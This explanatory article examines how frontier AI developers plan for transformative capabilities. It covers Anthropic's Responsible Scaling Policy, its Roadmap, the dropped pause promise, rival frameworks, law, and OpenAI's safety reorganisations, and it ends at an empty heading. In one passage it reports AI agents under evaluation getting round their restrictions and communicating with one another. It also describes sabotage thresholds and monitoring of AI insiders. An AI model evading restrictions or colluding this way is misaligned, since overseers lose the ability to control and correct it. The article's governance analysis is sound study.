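# How frontier AI developers organise strategic planning for transformative capabilities

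## What it means to plan for a transformative capability

Strategic planning for transformative capabilities means deciding how an AI company should change course when its models gain, or are about to gain, an ability with large effects on the outside world. Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, face this decision because they train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Their staff often find that a new model can do something its predecessors could not. Most of these abilities become product features. A few may call for a change of course, and it is not obvious who inside a company would notice them or have the power to act.

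A transformative capability is an ability of AI systems that could change the economy, security or the pace of research on a large scale. The usual example is the automation of AI research. Definitions differ on how large the change must be. In 2016 the grant-maker Holden Karnofsky reserved the word "transformative" for AI that causes a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, found the existing definitions ambiguous and proposed three levels. All three involve practically irreversible change, meaning that no motivated group has the will, knowledge and resources to undo it. Narrowly transformative AI brings such change to one domain, as nuclear weapons did to warfare. Transformative AI brings it to most of life, as electricity did, and radically transformative AI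 alters the basic measures of human welfare, as the industrial revolution did. These definitions refer to potential because nobody can be certain of the effect beforehand, and developers have to make their choices under the same uncertainty.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A "large" frontier developer also has annual revenue above $500 million. Regulators can count operations more easily than they can measure ability, but the count is a rough guide to what a model can do.

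### One ability, two paths

A model might become much better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Given the source code of a widely used operating system, it could find an error that reviewers have missed for years and write an exploit, a program that uses the error to crash the machine or take it over. The software's maintainers would want this ability so they could repair the error, and criminals would want it so they could break in. The ability is probably no more than narrowly transformative on Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's scale, but it is a convenient example because several developers have had to deal with it in public since April 2026.

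Product handling means building, pricing, safeguarding and releasing the capability through the company's ordinary routine. Testers measure the skill, and engineers train classifiers, which are automatic filters that recognise and block requests for exploits. Other staff write the documentation and set a price, and the company releases the model roughly on schedule. This can all be done carefully, and the safeguards may be better than those on any earlier model. But the company keeps the same customers, launch date and plan for the next model as it would for an ordinary improvement, such as a model becoming very good at spreadsheets.

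Strategic handling means treating the ability as a reason to change the company's plans, such as who gets access, what it builds next or whom it must tell. Executives now have to ask whether to release the model at all, whether the maintainers of vulnerable software should get it first, and whether the next training run should wait for better defences. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced one such decision, to give Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations and not to the general public.

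Strategic handling can also be reckless. A company that found a model was speeding up the company's research might change its plans by withholding the model from customers and devoting large amounts of computing power to it, in order to get further ahead of its rivals. In April 2026, the Understanding AI newsletter article *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* raised the related possibility that companies could start routinely keeping their best models for internal use.

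The two ways of handling an ability are ends of a scale, and several releases of 2026 fall between them. In June OpenAI judged that its model GPT-5.6 Sol did not cross the company's own risk threshold, yet gave it stronger safeguards and a phased release, beginning with roughly 20 customers approved by the Trump administration. According to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026), OpenAI limited the release at the government's request and hoped for broader availability within weeks. It is hard to argue that this changed the company's plans beyond the launch itself. In September OpenAI went somewhat further with its Astra model, preparing a broad release but keeping the full hacking power for a limited group of testers, as Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber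 capabilities*. OpenAI also restricted access to a life-sciences model, GPT-Rosalind, over biosecurity concerns, according to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026).

A release with extra safeguards can therefore sit almost anywhere on the scale, depending on how much else the developer changed along with it. Its position can also change over time. Glasswing began as an exception to how Anthropic released models, but within six months the arrangement had become part of the company's release practice. In October 2026 Anthropic opened an expanded verification programme, in which security teams apply for three tiers of access, and moved the Glasswing participants into one of those tiers.

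### Five signs of strategic handling

Outsiders cannot watch a company make up its mind, but a change of plan tends to leave marks. Five of them are observable, at least in part:

1. Access or release dates change. The company delays a model, narrows the group that may use it, or limits internal deployment, which is its own staff's use of the model. A delay for want of computing power does not count.
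2. The decision moves above the product team. Executives or the board settle a question that a launch manager would normally settle.
3. The company reassigns staff or computing power, and for longer than it takes to get one launch out.
4. The company tells governments or affected parties, such as the maintainers of software in which the model has found flaws. Early and unprompted notice counts for most.
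5. The company revises its longer-term plan: what it will train next, how fast, and what has to be in place first.

The timing of a disclosure can affect how strongly it suggests planning. In September 2026 Google reported that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during a test the previous May. Google disclosed this after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Because the disclosure followed a reporter's question, it is weak evidence that anyone had planned to make it.

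Anthropic's announcement of 30 November 2026 is a stronger case, with three of the signs at once. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, delayed training the company's next-generation model by at least six weeks to make it harder to steal and to improve its alignment (how well it follows human intentions and values). *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) also reported that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quoted Amodei as saying that the company had also delayed some general releases until its misuse classifiers improved, and had limited its own staff's use of a frontier model during testing. The longer-term plan had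 shifted two months earlier, when Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly.

It is less clear how far Anthropic's planning shifted. Amodei proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one, but Anthropic will try 14 days. The motive is also hard to isolate. The company's shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that responsible practices attract recruits and sometimes customers. The five signs are evidence of what a company did with its plans, but not of whether it acted for safety, profit or both.

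### Who could do the planning

At least six groups inside a frontier developer could do this work. Companies differ, but the usual division looks something like this:

| Group | What its members see | What they can usually decide |
|---|---|---|
| Product teams | Customer demand, reports of misuse, the launch schedule | Features, prices, routine safeguards |
| Research leaders | New abilities, often while training is still under way | What to train and which experiments get computing power |
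| Safety teams | Test results and the ways in which safeguards fail | Which tests to run and what to recommend |
| Separate policy or forecasting units | Trends across the industry, the worries of governments | What to study and advise; seldom a release |
| Executives | Summaries from every group, the finances, talks with officials | Releases, budgets, reassignments |
| The board | Mostly what executives bring to it | Who runs the company, and some releases if its rules say so |

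A company can give the planning to a separate unit, a team outside product and model development that studies or prepares for future capabilities. Or it can rely on embedded responsibility, in which people in the research and product teams do that work themselves. Both arrangements have to deal with the fact that the people who first learn of a capability are rarely the people who can change the plan.

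Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher at Anthropic known for his scepticism about AI hacking, wrote to colleagues within weeks of getting access to Mythos, "I don't think we should release Mythos yet," according to the Hindustan Times' *The Hacker Sent by Anthropic to Calm the Government's Nerves*. He had the knowledge and could recommend a delay, but only others could order one. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) base their argument in *Who Can Say No?* on this distinction. They write that the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop are held by different parties, with no structure connecting them. Their test of control is whether an identifiable person can halt a system, so a right to voice concern is not enough.

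Sometimes nobody yet has the knowledge that planning requires. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that engineers at OpenAI noticed unauthorised network traffic in May 2026 but realised only after an audit in July that AI agents under evaluation had been getting round their restrictions and communicating with one another. A separate planning unit could not have planned around a fact that the people closest to it had not recognised. This is a reason to put some of the planning near the work, but not a complete one, since the engineers were near the work and still missed it at first.

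### Planning, selling, testing and forecasting

Planning for a transformative capability means deciding what the company will do differently because of the capability's effects on the world. *Generative AI for Strategic Plan Development* (2025) uses a standard definition of strategic planning, in which leaders set out a vision of the future and identify the organisation's goals and objectives. That definition is too broad to help much here, since a plan to sell more subscriptions would meet it. Three other activities resemble planning for a transformative capability closely enough that a company can mistake them for it.

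Commercial strategy concerns how to earn money from the capability, and it can appear in the same document as a plan for the capability's wider effects. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview but also set a price of $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $125 per million of output, which participants would pay once their free credits ran out. Setting a price therefore doesn't prove that a company is treating the capability as an ordinary product, and a company may still earn revenue from a model it restricts.

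Safety testing measures what a model can do and whether its safeguards hold. Many tests check whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of ability defined in advance that triggers an assessment or a precaution. Developers set these thresholds in their safety frameworks, the published policies on which capabilities call for which precautions. For the hacking model, the strategic question is mostly who may obtain the capability. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that the frameworks contain little about this, although they set out what a developer must do as capability rises.

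Planning for a transformative capability means deciding what the company will do in each case that might arise, so a plan can be sound even when no forecast of what will happen, or when, is reliable. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026), a proposal for ministries and regulators, recommends arrangements that remain usable whether AI progress slows, continues or accelerates. Similarly, the management scholar Ethan Mollick wrote in his newsletter One Useful Thing in 2024 that very few of the organisations he spoke to were taking continued AI improvement seriously in their strategic planning, although organisations routinely prepare for other uncertain events, such as recessions and elections. He recommended scenario planning, in which managers work out how a strategy would fare in several possible futures without assuming that any one of them will happen.

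A developer could do all three of these things well and still not plan. Suppose its forecasters predict in January that its models will outperform most human hackers by summer. Careful tests in June confirm the forecast, the sales staff find eager buyers, and the company releases the model, with filters, on the date it had always intended. A developer with no forecast could still plan by deciding in advance that any model able to break into a major operating system goes to that system's maintainers first. Forecasts without plans also exist in practice. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, put the risk that AI kills all humans within a decade above ten per cent. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that he also said Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

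### What outsiders can see

Developers' internal plans are mostly secret, and the law largely allows this. California's statute requires a large frontier developer to publish a safety framework, and a report when it deploys a new frontier model. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party, so the developer does not have to publish a report on a model that stays inside the company. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months, but those summaries are exempt from public-records requests. A developer may also redact the documents it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, though it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit.

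Voluntary openness has run into the same obstacle. Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to give embedded evaluators (outside reviewers who work within the company) the kind of access that employees have. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither has fully delivered it, because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to hide.

The public learns about a developer's planning from documents, reorganisations, releases and testimony. A company writes its documents knowing that critics and regulators will read them. News of a reorganisation shows who moved but seldom why, and a release shows what the company decided but little about the options it rejected. Insiders who testify can fill in some of this, but most of them saw only their own part of the company, and some have a position to defend. Planning is hardest to observe for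 automated AI research, in which AI systems do or greatly speed up the work of the people who build AI. A developer can use that ability for months without releasing anything, so outsiders have no delayed launch or rejected customer from which to infer its plans.

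## What the companies' published plans commit them to

A developer's safety framework is usually the fullest public account of what the company will do as its models improve. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a good one to examine in detail because the company has published nine versions since September 2023 and explained most of the changes. Since February 2026, Anthropic has also listed dated goals in a companion document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which is closer to a plan in the ordinary sense.

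### How a test result becomes a decision

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, has four capability thresholds:

- A model can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential.
- A model can replace the scarce specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need in order to develop a new weapon of that kind, with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse.
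- AI systems have enough access, autonomy and capacity for deceit that they could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely.
- AI systems can automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as energy, weapons and AI itself.

None of the four thresholds in Anthropic's framework concerns hacking. Yet hacking ability led the company to restrict Mythos Preview in April, which was one of its most conspicuous changes of plan that year.

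Suppose that a new model turns out to be much better at biology than its predecessor. The finding then goes through roughly these steps:

1. Anthropic's specialists gather test results and other evidence, and judge whether the model has crossed a threshold. They have no fixed pass mark, because the company holds that it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will settle the question.
2. They draft a Risk Report. For each kind of catastrophe it estimates the risk that remains after safeguards, and it explains whether the benefits justify that risk.
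3. Colleagues look for weaknesses in the draft, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders as well.
4. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what happens to development and deployment.
5. They send the decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that elects most of the board.

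The board and the Trust therefore normally hear of a decision after the executives have made it. They must explicitly approve it only when a "marginal risk analysis", the argument that Anthropic's model adds little risk because other developers' models already pose the same risk, plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. For example, if a rival were selling a model that gave novices the same help with pathogens and had weaker filters, Anthropic might reason that releasing its own model would change little. Besides getting approval, Anthropic would have to publish how its models and safeguards compare with the rival's, how far the comparison influenced the decision, and what it had done to warn the public and push for regulation.

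If the biology model has crossed only the lower weapons threshold, Anthropic must keep protections at least as strong as its existing ones, which include classifiers, restricted exemptions for trusted users, and bounties for people who find ways around the filters. At the higher threshold, it would extend those protections to more uses and recommend to policymakers ways to detect the most likely threats. Most of this is demanding product handling. Only the recommendations to policymakers clearly match one of the signs of strategic handling, and no step automatically stops development.

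Anthropic's deadlines are also loose. It publishes Risk Reports every three to six months rather than with each release. It must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose main risks it has already analysed in public. For a model in internal use, the company has 30 days to publish this analysis after it determines that the model could pose significantly greater risks from sabotage or automated research. Staff could be using the model throughout that time. The next Risk Report would then examine whether the decision to use it had been reasonable.

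Employees have some means of checking the executives. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report, and staff can report suspected breaches anonymously. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

### A plan with dates

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap (2026) sets goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy, most of which need several departments to work together. The company calls the document a "forcing function" and expects a public date to make people in different reporting lines prioritise work that might otherwise lose out. It acknowledges in its policy that this work competes for staff and money and can conflict with immediate commercial priorities. The goals are not binding commitments, but Anthropic promises to grade itself on them publicly and to try not to weaken a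 goal merely because it failed to meet it.

Anthropic's record for 2026 is mixed but unusually easy to follow. By 2 April it had met two goals: starting two "moonshot" projects, which explore unconventional defences against the world's best-resourced attackers, and finishing an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. The company had said that within six weeks of the report it would either publish a follow-up goal or announce that there would be none. On 5 May it announced that there would be none, saying that a major data-retention project was already under way and that other internal processes would keep it moving.

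On the same day, Anthropic moved the target date for the first phase of the moonshot work from 15 May to 30 September. It wanted the people and resources for a broader programme of security improvements, due by July 2027. After early discussions, it also doubted that isolated computer networks were feasible within one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive. This looks like real planning, since the company compared two uses of the same resources and gave its reasons. It also shows that a target date has little force once managers prefer another project.

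Anthropic met one of its goals early. It had aimed to build, by January 2027, an internal method of finding jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) that was at least as good as all the participants in its bounty programme combined. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company finished on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it had run on its biological-weapons classifiers since April. Anthropic had been only moderately confident of success, so it had not picked an easy target for show. But it set the goal, designed the comparison and judged the result itself.

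The type of goal also changed over the year. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) describes a version of the Roadmap dated 19 October, in which Anthropic committed to producing a policy framework on the pace of AI development. The company had concluded that rules about releasing dangerous models might not be enough without measures to address the speed of research.

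### Automated AI research, from definition to declaration

In October 2024, Anthropic added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI development, and it has redefined the threshold several times since. Under version 3.4, the company reaches the threshold if its models become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost (within a factor of five). It also reaches the threshold if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably include the automation of research.

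"Dramatic" here means twice the baseline rate of progress, or two years' progress in one. Anthropic illustrates this with a baseline year in which computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, giving a 3 × 3 = 9-fold increase in "effective" scale. Two such years give a 9 × 9 = 81-fold increase, so doubling the rate means achieving roughly that increase in a single year. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough by itself, because it would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

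The doubling must hold against both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the change, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

This last condition excludes a case that many people would regard as transformative. Suppose human researchers were running out of ideas, so that the yearly gain would have fallen from 9-fold to 3-fold without AI, but AI systems kept it at 9-fold. AI would be doing much of the work, but the threshold would not be crossed because overall progress had not sped up. Anthropic made this explicit in July. It wants the threshold to mark the start of self-reinforcing AI improvement, and admits that this has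 been hard to define measurably.

In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) wrote in the policy's version log that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force, but that ruling this out was getting harder and depended on more subjective judgement than the company liked. The May Roadmap forecast that AI systems could plausibly automate or dramatically accelerate top-tier research "as soon as early 2027". Anthropic expected to have met most of its goals by then.

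The declaration came sooner, in the prospectus for Anthropic's share offering. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traced it through three versions of the document. On 26 October the company warned investors that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. On 10 November it stated that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. In an assessment published a day earlier, the company had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold.

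Both statements can be true, because the definition covers a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects. The gap between the forecast and the declaration is therefore smaller than it looks. A company that expects a doubling in early 2027 could properly declare the threshold met in autumn 2026, which would give it some time to prepare. Outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic did this, because the filing does not name the future models or give the size or date of the expected speed-up. The evaluator METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the threshold.

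Four of the measures that Anthropic planned for this threshold had target dates in the May Roadmap:

| Measure | Target date | Distance from the declaration |
|---|---|---|
| First phase of the moonshot security projects | 30 September 2026 | 41 days before |
| Systematic checks of Claude's behaviour and training | 1 October 2026 | 40 days before |
| Internal jailbreak-finding that matches the bounty programme | 1 January 2027 | 52 days after (finished on 6 October) |
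| "Eyes on everything" | 1 January 2027 | 52 days after |

The dates are Anthropic's targets and sometimes differ from when it finished. "Eyes on everything" is the measure most closely tied to automated research. It means keeping central records of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders, whether people or AI systems. Anthropic declared the threshold met about seven weeks before its deadline for this monitoring and almost eight months before the broader security programme was due.

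At this point, the policy required Anthropic to pursue the measures in the table, publish Risk Reports on their status, and have at least one disinterested outside expert review the reports. It did not require the company to slow down. A full external review becomes compulsory when a report covers a "highly capable" model, one that has itself crossed the threshold, and leaves out information that readers would need to judge the risk. On a literal reading, a declaration about the company's overall rate of progress does not make any existing model highly capable, so it may not have triggered that duty.

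Anthropic was slow to explain the declaration publicly. On 5 November Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of its safety work, promised a report within weeks on where the company stood in relation to its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). A week later, Zinner found no announcement of the declaration in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

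At the end of the month, the company delayed its next model. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reported that pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, had moved from November to January, which delays everything that depends on the new model. Johnson quoted Amodei as saying that he could extend the delay if progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory by January.

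Amodei presented these steps as voluntary moves towards legislation he wants, and they went beyond what the threshold required. The 14-day wait before using a new model in AI research applies only to research aimed at making future models more capable, so the new model can work on safety from the first day, and older models can carry on as before. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considered the wait hopelessly short. He supposed, as an optimistic case, that six more generations of Claude would separate the start of runaway self-improvement from dangerously capable AI. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, while six of the 60- to 90-day waits that Amodei proposes for the law would total 360 to 540.

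### The promise to pause

The first version of the Responsible Scaling Policy contained a stronger promise. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic committed in 2023 to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of risk. The promise applied whatever other companies did. Anthropic removed it on 24 February 2026, in a rewrite that it said kept what had worked and made its decisions more open to scrutiny (Anthropic, 2026).

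Anthropic argues for the change on collective action grounds, because the danger to society depends on all the developers together. If one of them stops to build better safeguards and the rest continue, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace. The one that stopped would also lose its ability to study the most advanced models and its influence over the others, so the world could end up less safe than if it had carried on. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported an executive as saying that unilateral commitments make little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

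Version 3.4 replaces the old promise with conditional ones. Anthropic will delay as necessary if it has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will also delay if there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety, and Anthropic's own precautions are worse than theirs. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay.

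These conditions do not cover the case that matters most for the argument, a close race against a careless rival. In such a race, Anthropic would have no clear lead and not all of its competitors would have strong safety measures, so neither promise to delay would apply. Anthropic would still be free to pause, which its policy has made explicit since April, but outsiders could not hold it to doing so.

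Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits Anthropic for announcing in advance that it would not keep the promise, but still counts the promise as broken. He argues that people relied on it when they made important decisions, and that its removal makes it harder for governments and other laboratories to trust the next commitment. Anthropic's defenders can reply that the policy was always open to revision, and that earlier versions specifically allowed for rivals who did not make similar commitments.

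The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Anthropic's case is about what would happen if it had to keep its promise to pause, when pausing alone might achieve little. The critics care more about the years before that, when a credible promise can attract staff, reassure officials and make it easier for competitors to promise the same. I think Anthropic's case is also weaker for being hypothetical. The company concedes in its policy that the situation it describes had not yet arisen, yet it gave up a promise that was already doing some good.

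Anthropic's statements since then about slowing down are hard to reconcile. In September Amodei called for slower progress across the industry. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the October prospectus as ruling out most slowing by Anthropic alone and making AI that improves AI the core of the business plan. Amodei's essay announcing the unilateral delay of 30 November still called a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might get there first and the benefits are great. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This resembles the old promise but sets no threshold or procedure, and Mowshowitz objects that Amodei does not explain how he would find out he was wrong.

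### How the other developers' frameworks compare

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI published their own frameworks in 2025. Companies revise these documents often, so this comparison applies to the 2025 versions and may not describe what each company does now.

Most of the published plans leave decisions to executives, as Anthropic's does. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the chief executive or a delegate decides, though the board can reverse the decision. Microsoft gave decisions to the executive in charge of its AI governance programme, and Meta gave them to a leadership team. Google DeepMind referred them to internal governance bodies.

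The companies differed more over what a crossed threshold changes. OpenAI required adequate safeguards before releasing a model at its "High" level. At its "Critical" level, it also required them during development, and would halt further development until it had specified them. For automated research, Critical could mean achieving a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months, which is a much higher threshold than Anthropic's doubling. Meta would not release a model that reached its high-risk level and would stop developing one at its critical level, but its framework covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Microsoft committed to pausing if it found a risk it could not sufficiently reduce. Google DeepMind required a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before release and, for automated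 research, before large-scale internal use too. xAI relied more on how its models behaved than on what they could do. One target was for a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries.

The five frameworks contained little forecasting. Google DeepMind's came closest, with "early warning" tests meant to raise an alert before a model reached a critical level. None of the five gave a date by which the company expected to cross a future threshold, though Anthropic's later Roadmap did.

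Several companies' plans also let them take account of rivals. OpenAI could relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind noted that some precautions lose much of their value unless the whole field adopts them. Meta's thresholds depended on whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, and Microsoft considered how much a model added to tools already available. Under definitions like these, a competitor's release can lower the measured risk of a company's own model without the company having to invoke an exception. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its plan brought it closer to the rest of the industry, though with more disclosure when a decision rests on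 what rivals are doing.

### What the law adds

The nearest thing in law to a duty to plan ahead is in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Companies can sign this voluntary code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories to its safety chapter commit to defining tiers of risk and estimating when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, but the company must justify it and state its assumptions. The company must give the estimate to the regulator but need not publish it in full.

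The Code's rules on internal governance require signatories to assign responsibility for overseeing serious risks, managing them, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing independent assurance. Signatories must also give the people responsible enough money, staff and authority. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed the whole Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

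California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they set thresholds, how they review their precautions before releasing a model or using one extensively inside the company, and what internal governance makes sure that this happens. They must also follow the framework, update it at least once a year and explain any material change within 30 days. The statute does not prescribe what the governance should be or require developers to forecast, so a company that wrote a modest framework and kept to it would comply.

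This gives developers a reason to promise less in the document that binds them. Anthropic meets the statute through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework and keeps its more ambitious plans in the voluntary policy. The advocate Nathan Calvin, whose criticisms appear in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, complains that the compliance document has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei answered Calvin's wider list of complaints with examples of sacrifices Anthropic had made, including its support for Senate Bill 53 and the delay of Mythos. These examples are fair evidence that the company is willing to make sacrifices, but they do not make its plans for internal use enforceable.

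### Plans for superhuman AI

Capability thresholds mostly concern the next few advances in AI capability. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has asked independent experts to judge whether companies also have a strategy for later systems that surpass people in most fields. In the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, the experts graded eight developers and gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, a C+. For the second edition in a row, no company scored above a D in existential safety, the category that covers plans for controlling superhuman AI. The reviewers found that none had a credible plan for preventing loss of control, although several were openly trying to build such AI.

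The grades are based largely on public documents and on what companies chose to disclose, so a developer with a good secret plan would also get a low grade. They predate Anthropic's Roadmap, which would probably have earned some credit for its dates and its work on monitoring. Even so, the Roadmap's furthest target is July 2027, and its goals concern better security, testing and oversight of AI development. It does not describe how people would keep control of systems more capable than themselves.

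## How the companies are organised and reorganised

The published frameworks leave most decisions to executives, so a company's planning depends on who brings new capabilities to their attention and what staff and computing power those people control. OpenAI has tried the most arrangements. Since 2023 it has had at least four teams and one senior post devoted to preparing for advanced AI. By August 2026 it had closed three of the teams, the holder of the post had left, and the company was disputing a report that it had disbanded the fourth team.

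### OpenAI's planning units

Most of these units existed to prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI) or for the more capable systems that might follow it. AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

| Unit | Period | Task | Leadership | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | July 2023 to May 2024 | Solve the main technical problems of aligning superhuman AI within four years | Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, and Jan Leike | OpenAI dissolved it after both leaders left |
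| AGI Readiness | Until October 2024 | Advise on how ready OpenAI and the world were for AGI | Miles Brundage, a senior adviser | OpenAI moved its staff to other teams when Brundage resigned |
| Mission Alignment | September 2024 to February 2026 | Promote the company's mission, that AGI should benefit all of humanity | Joshua Achiam | OpenAI moved its seven employees to other teams |
| Chief futurist (a post) | February to July 2026 | Assess the long-term risks and benefits of AI | Achiam | He left, and OpenAI named no successor at the time |
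| Preparedness | From 2023 | Assess catastrophic risks from new models and find ways to contain them | Aleksander Madry, then several others; its subject leaders now report to the head of safety | OpenAI denies having disbanded it |

Superalignment started with the largest promise, a public pledge from OpenAI of 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023. Lawfare pointed out that this was a serious commitment for a business whose main expense is computing. But the pledge did not specify how much the team would get in any one year. Fortune (2024) reported that nobody told the team whether to expect 20 per cent in each of four years, 5 per cent in each, or 1 or 2 per cent for three years and most of it in the fourth.

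The team lasted about ten months. On the last of those readings, OpenAI could have given it almost no computing power in that time without technically breaking its promise. All of Fortune's sources agreed that the team never received close to 20 per cent, and Leike complained when he resigned that it had been struggling to get computing power.

Mission Alignment had little in common with Superalignment, though The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* described it as Superalignment's successor. Superalignment was meant to do technical research that needed a large share of the company's computers. Mission Alignment was a team of seven that promoted the company's stated purpose, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. When OpenAI broke the team up, Achiam became chief futurist. *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua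 Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’* (Panda, 2026) quoted him describing the new role in almost the same words as the team's mission.

According to 莊, in *OpenAI再失一名元老！*, Achiam worked closely on regulation with Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs. His work was therefore closer to the company's dealings with governments than to its decisions about models. In *OpenAI首席未来学家宣布离职，商业化与安全路线裂痕加剧*, a report from the Chinese business news service Yicai, 吕 (2026) described the post as nominal and wrote that it carried no right to review products before launch. His old team probably did not have much of that power either. Achiam's last day was 24 July, less than six months after his appointment. He gave no particular reason for leaving and said that he could also work towards safe AGI from outside the leading laboratories.

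Preparedness matters most for planning because its assessments directly affect whether OpenAI can release a model. OpenAI has repeatedly switched between having one person lead this work and dividing it among several teams. Madry led the team from 2023 until July 2024, when Sam Altman, the chief executive, moved him to a research project and put two other executives in charge, as Reuters' *OpenAI assigns new project to AI safety leader Madry in revamp* reported. By April 2025 one of the two, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had stepped down as head. OpenAI said then that several teams shared the work and that its Safety Advisory Group handled governance. In February 2026 it returned to a single head, hiring Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic, but he ran Preparedness for only about five months.

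In July 2026 OpenAI reorganised its safety work more broadly. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose job now covered both research and safety. Chen wanted safety staff to have "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions". According to The Next Web, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left, and Saachi Jain became interim head.

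### What is in dispute about Preparedness

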